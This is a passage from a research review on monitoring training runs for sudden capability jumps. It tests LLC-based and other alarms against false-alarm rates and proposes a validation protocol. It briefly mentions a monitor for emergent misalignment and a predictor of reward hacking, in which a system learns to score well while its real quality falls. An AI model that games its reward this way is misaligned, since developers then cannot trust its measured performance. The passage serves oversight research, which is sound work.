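Howe's first set of blocked runs contained 10 networks trained on text without repetition and 5 networks with only one layer. The alarm sounded in none of them. The test was easier than Howe had intended, because the previous-token head did not form in the networks trained on text without repetition, where attending to the previous token brought no benefit.

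Howe therefore designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which attention to the previous token helps with prediction even when nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs with this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. The first part of the mechanism had formed because it was useful for something else, and the rest could never form.

An alarm that combined two signals solved the problem. It sounded only if the same evaluation showed both that the previous-token head was present and that the model had begun to improve at copying. It did not sound in any of the 33 blocked runs across both kinds of language, although 33 runs are too few to rule out a modest false-alarm rate. In the trap language, its median lead was 1,900 steps, and the alarms in 10 runs came in the same order as the jumps. This is a very good record, but the method requires knowing the mechanism and having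 a test for the ability.

An alarm based on the LLC would probably give a false alarm here too. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the estimated LLC changed while previous-token heads were forming, and a measure of overall complexity doesn't show whether a new head will become part of an induction mechanism.

Howe's grokking experiments show that general-purpose signals can also mislead. In 466 runs, the most promising indicator was a spectral probe that needed no labels and at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps. When Howe fixed the rule and tested it on new runs, it gave false alarms in networks that could not generalise. The probe had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training procedure, which shifted the time of grokking. Every forecaster that Howe tried failed on one set of arithmetic runs. In those runs, the networks that could not generalise showed more signs of progress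 than the successful ones did before their jumps, so no alarm could keep false alarms to 5 per cent.

Tuning a forecaster to avoid false alarms can make it fail when the training procedure changes. Howe built one that combined several measurements and gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms in networks structurally unable to generalise. It failed when Howe controlled the size of the weights during training, because the measurements that had suppressed false alarms no longer behaved as before. A version without those measurements still gave leads of thousands of steps, but it gave more false alarms in networks that could not generalise. A developer who changes the training procedure would therefore have to test the forecaster again.

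### The empty row for the LLC

An alarm can reliably detect a change without predicting it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally. The alarm sounds when the estimated rate of misaligned answers reaches 6 per cent. In the 24 runs where both the estimated and observed rates crossed that level, the alarm was early in 4, on time in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead time was zero. The false-positive rate was 2.0 per cent, and all five false positives came from runs that later crossed the level. Even without advance warning, a developer could use such a monitor to stop a run promptly.

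The table compares the signals proposed as advance warnings. Lead times are in training steps, and dashes mark what nobody has measured.

| Signal | Study | What the developer needs | Lead | False alarms | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | Xu, modular arithmetic | training data | 600–1,600 | defect also rose on both operations that never grokked | 290,000 parameters |
| Commutator defect | Xu, SCAN and Dyck | training data | 200–112,000, with one jump missed | — | up to 1.5 million parameters |
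| Class separation | *ILDR* | labelled test examples | 950 on average, none with more training data | — | one to four layers |
| Spectral residual | Wang, Ying and Kanamori | training data | median 1,068 | 6 of 12 | two layers |
| Representation rank | Billa | examples of the task | about 49,000 on one hard task, none on seven easy ones | — | up to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Batch and context size | Aoyama and colleagues | formula fitted to earlier runs | known before training | — | up to 7 billion parameters |
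| Previous-token head | Howe | known mechanism | median 975 | 0 of 15, but 10 of 10 in the trap language | two layers |
| Previous-token head plus copying | Howe | known mechanism and a test of the ability | median 1,900 in the trap language | 0 of 33 | two layers |
| LLC | none | training data | — | — | — |

The only alarm that has worked well in both kinds of language relies on detailed knowledge of the ability. The LLC doesn't require such knowledge, so the fairest comparisons are with the commutator defect and the spectral residual. Neither reliably separates networks that will grok from those that never will. An LLC alarm that caught most grokking runs with clearly fewer than 6 false alarms in 12 would be an advance, even if its lead time were no longer than theirs.

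An LLC alarm for induction heads would have to meet a higher standard: predict differences between seeds, give much more warning than the 50 steps the loss threshold gives, and not go off in the trap language. Howe trained all 118 language models on a single consumer graphics card and has released the training and scoring code, so someone could retrain the same models, estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, and fill in the last row for a two-layer transformer.

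## Obstacles to validating a monitor

Suppose someone retrains Howe's two-layer transformers, estimates the LLC at each checkpoint, and reports an alarm with a long lead time and no false alarms. The strength of that evidence depends on how they defined the jump and how many blocked runs they trained. A developer of a large model would also need some reason to think the same alarm rule works at a different scale and with a different training procedure.

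### Deciding what counts as a jump

To check whether a monitor's alarm was correct, researchers must first establish when the jump happened, and the answer can depend on how the task is scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) studied this problem in models of different sizes, but it also affects checkpoints from a single run. They found that more than 92 per cent of the claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, relied on one of two scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. On arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly with size when the whole answer had to be right. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in the same answers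 instead, the improvement was gradual.

Small tests can create the same illusion. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of getting each token right, it gets a five-token answer right about 0.24 per cent of the time. On a 100-question test, it has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

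Later work found jumps that this explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests intermediate checkpoints, as a monitor would, on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy started to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, as did two continuous scores, the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the model's probabilities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to flag sudden abilities, which divides the total improvement by a typical improvement between neighbouring model sizes. Four successively larger models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a value of 8.5, below the threshold, even though the last step is a rise of 70 percentage points. A tester therefore has to check each reported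 jump separately.

A continuous score is better for testing an LLC monitor because it shows whether the network itself changed quickly. An all-or-nothing score may still be the better measure of danger. If a harmful procedure fails whenever one of its ten steps is wrong, a steady gain in reliability can make it usable suddenly. The risk then jumps without an abrupt change in the network, and there is no reason to expect the LLC to change direction. A tester could use the continuous score to find when the jump happened and separately record when the model becomes able to complete the procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that a jump also persists across changes in the prompt and in the slice of data, and that it has an underlying mechanism.

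The criterion for dating a jump should be an absolute score, fixed before the run. Howe first dated jumps by when a run reached half of its own maximum score, but had to abandon this rule after outliers spoiled it twice. The rule also would not have worked for live monitoring, because a run's maximum is unknown until the run ends.

Even an absolute criterion is hard to apply when abilities appear and disappear during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the open model OLMo3-32B worked sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. A model that copied the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic would answer 4. Accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The swings also appeared in the models' probabilities,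 so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

If an ability comes and goes during training, a rule that requires three successful checkpoints in a row could miss it, while counting from the first success would date it early and ignore the later losses. For a dangerous ability, it makes sense to count the first appearance and record each disappearance and return as a separate event. Otherwise a tester could look at the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve and then choose the date that fits it best.

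### Chance differences between runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured how much the timing of a jump varies by chance. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the model read a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and had to predict the missing token. They counted the ability as present once the model ranked the correct token as most likely, and used binary search to find when this first happened.

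Models that differed only in their seed learned the task at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, though ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between consecutive checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain these jumps either. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model had to identify which of two people a sentence referred to.

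Baherwani and colleagues used elementary tasks, each consisting of a single example. When they tried several examples of the repetition task, the same model often learned them at different times. A benchmark that averages over many examples may therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one example.

A forecaster who knows only the training settings can therefore give at most a probability that the ability will appear and a range of likely times. If 70 per cent of runs acquire the ability, a forecast of 70 per cent for every run is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between runs. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.21, and an LLC monitor would need a lower error to show that it provides information about individual runs.

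How much a monitor could improve on predictions from the training settings depends on where the randomness comes from. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so much of what the model needed was already in place. They think each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why adding heads speeds up learning in their synthetic tasks.

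If training finds the last piece by chance, with the same probability at every step, no earlier measurement of the network can predict precisely when the jump will happen. With an average wait of 10,000 steps, 90 per cent of waits would fall between about 500 and 30,000 steps, and even a perfect monitor could not narrow that range. Nobody has shown that these jumps are so unpredictable. They were more predictable in Howe's small transformers, where the previous-token head made it possible to predict induction to within 300 steps.

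Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show whether a complexity measure changes shortly before a capability jump. After the first 1,000 steps, they are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If a capability jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers cannot tell whether the measure changed less than 1,000 steps earlier.

The randomness also affects whether a model learns the ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained with a continuous measure of loss in place of accuracy. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size, although performance with any one seed could jump suddenly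 from one size to the next.

They found a similar split in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored almost nothing and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The successful runs had mainly relearned how to answer in the right format. The training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster.

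Overall behaviour varies much less between runs than single skills do. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that models first matched the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. In models trained on the same text, the probabilities given to individual words correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between different architectures. If the curve of a whole-model LLC mostly follows these shared phases, it will look much the same in every run and will not show which run is about to gain a particular skill.

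A good way to test an alarm against chance is to fork the run. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor, such as data order. A tester could fork a run when the alarm sounds and, at the same step, fork other runs that have had no alarm. The alarm has detected something that makes the jump likely if the continuations after it all jump soon and at nearly the same time, but not if their jump times are as scattered as those in the other group. Forking also takes less compute than starting again, because only the rest of the run has to be repeated.

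### What a few blocked runs can show

A developer usually trains a large model only once, with no matched run in which the ability cannot form, so they cannot measure how often an alarm sounds in such runs. Howe built 33 such runs for small transformers, and the alarm that combined two signals never sounded. This result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 8.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate the chance of 33 silent runs is (1 − 0.087)³³, or about 5 per cent.

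| Blocked runs, all without an alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The calculation treats the runs as independent samples of the cases a developer cares about, but Howe's runs came from several designs. Only ten used the hardest design, the trap language, and for those alone the limit is 26 per cent. Small samples leave as much doubt when some alarms do sound. The spectral residual of Wang, Ying and Kanamori gave false alarms in 6 of 12 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21 to 79 per cent.

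Blocked runs are possible with larger models. Barez and colleagues describe three models with 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and others trained on 550 billion tokens each, using different filters to remove text related to hazardous biology. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Researchers could estimate the LLC during such runs, but even if all three counted as blocked and none triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63 per cent. The runs would also be useful only if unfiltered models acquire the knowledge in a jump, and factual knowledge tends to build up slowly.

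The practical alternative is to train many small blocked runs and a few large ones. The small runs can expose a bad alarm with little compute, and the large ones can reveal a large change with scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* recommends a library of blocked runs as the most useful part of its method for large developers to adopt.

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per checkpoint can still raise many false alarms over a run. Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints and 5 jumps, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of the jumps but also raises an alarm at 5 per cent of the other checkpoints. It will give about 50 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones, so about one alarm in 12 will be correct. With a higher alarm threshold, the monitor gives fewer false alarms but misses more jumps. The table assumes normally distributed noise and jumps that all move the signal by the same amount.

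| False alarms per checkpoint | Jumps detected | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 1% | 75% | 3.7 | 10 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 2.4 | 1 | 71% |

Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If each alarm stops training, developers will soon turn the monitor off. If it only triggers extra tests automatically, the developer examines about 54 checkpoints closely instead of 1,000 and still catches most of the jumps as they happen. Triggering extra tests is probably the most realistic use for a noisy monitor, provided the tests take much more compute than the LLC estimates.

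### Rare skills in a whole-model number

A dangerous skill may matter for very little of a model's training text. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, show why the LLC estimate can miss such skills. They break the statistics of a language into patterns, ordered from strong to weak, and prove that under certain assumptions removing the weakest patterns hardly changes the estimate. The sampler used to estimate the LLC is in effect measuring the loss landscape for a simplified version of the data.

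Chen and Murfet suggest that this insensitivity may also be why the method gives sensible results at checkpoints that are not minima. The loss may be near a minimum on the patterns the network has learned while still sloping on the rest. If so, the same insensitivity that makes the estimates usable partway through training would also make rare skills hard to detect.

Their proof requires the gradient to change slowly enough as the parameters move. In the settings they discuss for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the curvature must stay below 30. They could not find measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest curvature of about 150 in a small image network. The theorem may therefore not strictly apply to language models, though a rough calculation supports its conclusion.

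The estimate is nβ times the rise in average loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million and lowers the model's loss on those tokens by 5 nats. If the sampler's noise destroyed the skill, the average loss would rise by 0.000005. With nβ = 30, this would add 0.00015 to an estimate that is in the hundreds for Pythia models. To add 1 to the estimate, a 5-nat skill would have to affect about one token in 150.

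Raising nβ makes weaker patterns visible, which is why Chen and Murfet compare it to a resolution dial, but large values also make the sampler less stable. The other remedy is to choose different data. If the same skill affected one in ten tokens of the text used for the estimate, losing it would add 15. A developer who is unsure which text to use could track the refined LLC on several fixed collections, such as chemistry, computer security and persuasive writing, and count the false alarms from all of them together. This would cover areas of concern without a test for each ability, but would still miss a skill that nobody thought to include.

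When an alarm goes off, the developer also has to find out what changed. One good way is to compare the loss on individual examples before and after the alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a method called POLCA that groups examples whose losses change in similar ways during training. It revealed concepts that a model had learned abruptly, even though there was no visible sign in the overall loss. They also report a study in which Chang and others tracked the loss on a million separate tokens through five training runs.

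These methods could identify the new skill, or at least produce a list of examples for someone to read. They are also serious alternatives to the LLC because they need less compute. Measuring the loss on a million tokens takes one pass through the model per checkpoint, whereas each LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model processes about 26 million tokens and requires gradients. To justify the extra compute, an LLC monitor would have to find changes that the individual losses do not reveal.

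### When the training recipe changes

A threshold that works for one training procedure may fail for another. Wang, Ying and Kanamori's residual alarm missed every jump on a second set of seeds, even though it compared each run with its own baseline. In Howe's grokking experiments, thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition did not work for the other.

Howe had more success with a rule based on knowledge of the mechanism. Earlier experiments had shown how large a network's weights can be for it to generalise. Howe combined that fixed range with a measure of what the network had learned, instead of fitting a threshold for weight size to the new runs. When the training procedure changed, the rule kept a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no jumps. Nobody knows a comparable range for the LLC, so a developer would have to recalibrate the alarm after every major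 change.

Some changes in the recipe would affect the LLC estimate directly. Developers often change the mixture of training data partway through a run. If the sampler uses the current mixture, the estimate can move when the mixture changes, even though the parameters are the same. Using one fixed collection of text avoids this, but the estimate may then not reflect skills that come from the new data. The simplest solution is to estimate the LLC twice at the changeover, once on each mixture, and treat the difference as a change of scale.

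During reinforcement learning, a developer would have to use the version of the LLC based on regret. It does not require knowing the best possible reward, which cancels out of the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ × (reward at the checkpoint − average reward of the sampled parameters).

The obstacle is the number of episodes. Each ordinary estimate for the gridworld mouse used 144 million. If each episode were a one-minute task for a language model, one estimate would take about 274 years of running time. Far fewer episodes might be enough, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

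Other signals are already available for this phase. Barez and colleagues describe a model that predicts reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well while its real quality falls. Their model uses the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the outputs and how far the system has drifted from its starting point. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it assigns the higher risk to the first 82 per cent of the time.

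Later training can also bring out differences that ordinary tests of a checkpoint do not show. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematical training to checkpoints of one model taken at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. If testers date abilities only by prompting the raw checkpoints, they may count an LLC alarm as false when it detected an ability that appears only after further training. Briefly finetuning the checkpoints on either side of each alarm would help distinguish such alarms from false ones.

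### A protocol for testing an LLC monitor

Induction heads in small transformers are the best place to start testing a monitor, because the jump is sharp, researchers know how to block it, and Howe's results provide a baseline to beat.

1. **Fix the event.** Before training, choose a continuous score, an absolute level and the number of consecutive evaluations that must reach it. Decide how to count an ability that disappears and returns.
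2. **Calibrate, then freeze.** Use about 30 runs that differ only in their seed, together with some blocked runs, to choose the sampler's settings, the text for the estimates, the smoothing and the alarm rule. The rule should specify whether it responds to rises, falls or both. Publish all of this before the next runs begin.
3. **Compute the alarm during training.** Use only the checkpoints saved so far, and date the alarm by when the calculation finishes. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the estimate alone would add about 3.5 hours.
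4. **Train new blocked runs.** If 59 runs produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5 per cent. If one of them produces an alarm, it takes 93 runs in total to support the same claim. Include runs in which part of the mechanism forms for another reason, as in Howe's trap language.
5. **Compare with cheap alternatives.** Tune alarms based on the training loss, the loss on individual examples, the size of the weights and the Hessian trace with the same care and to the same false-alarm rate. Also include an alarm that always sounds at a fixed step. Report the lead time together with how well each alarm predicts the order of the jumps, since either figure can look good on its own.
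6. **Run a blind test.** Apply the frozen rule once to about 20 new runs, some of which use a different learning rate, batch size or language. The people who operate the monitor should not see the test scores, or know which runs are blocked, until they have submitted their alarms.

The 30 calibration runs, 59 blocked runs and 20 blind runs add up to 109. If each LLC curve took about 200 hours, as the one for Hoogland and colleagues' small language model did, the estimates would need almost 22,000 processor-hours. Howe's jumps came within the first 7,400 steps, so the runs could be much shorter, and the calibration runs would show how sparse the checkpoints can be before the lead time shortens.

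This protocol tests whether the LLC is competitive on an ability that researchers already understand. The LLC's main attraction is that it might reveal an ability nobody is looking for, which needs a separate experiment. One group could toss a coin for each of 20 runs to decide whether to add examples of a secret skill to the training data. A second group would then use only the LLC curves to identify which runs had acquired something extra, and when. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2 per cent of the time. Repeating the experiment with rarer skills would show how common a skill has to be in the training data before the monitor can detect it.
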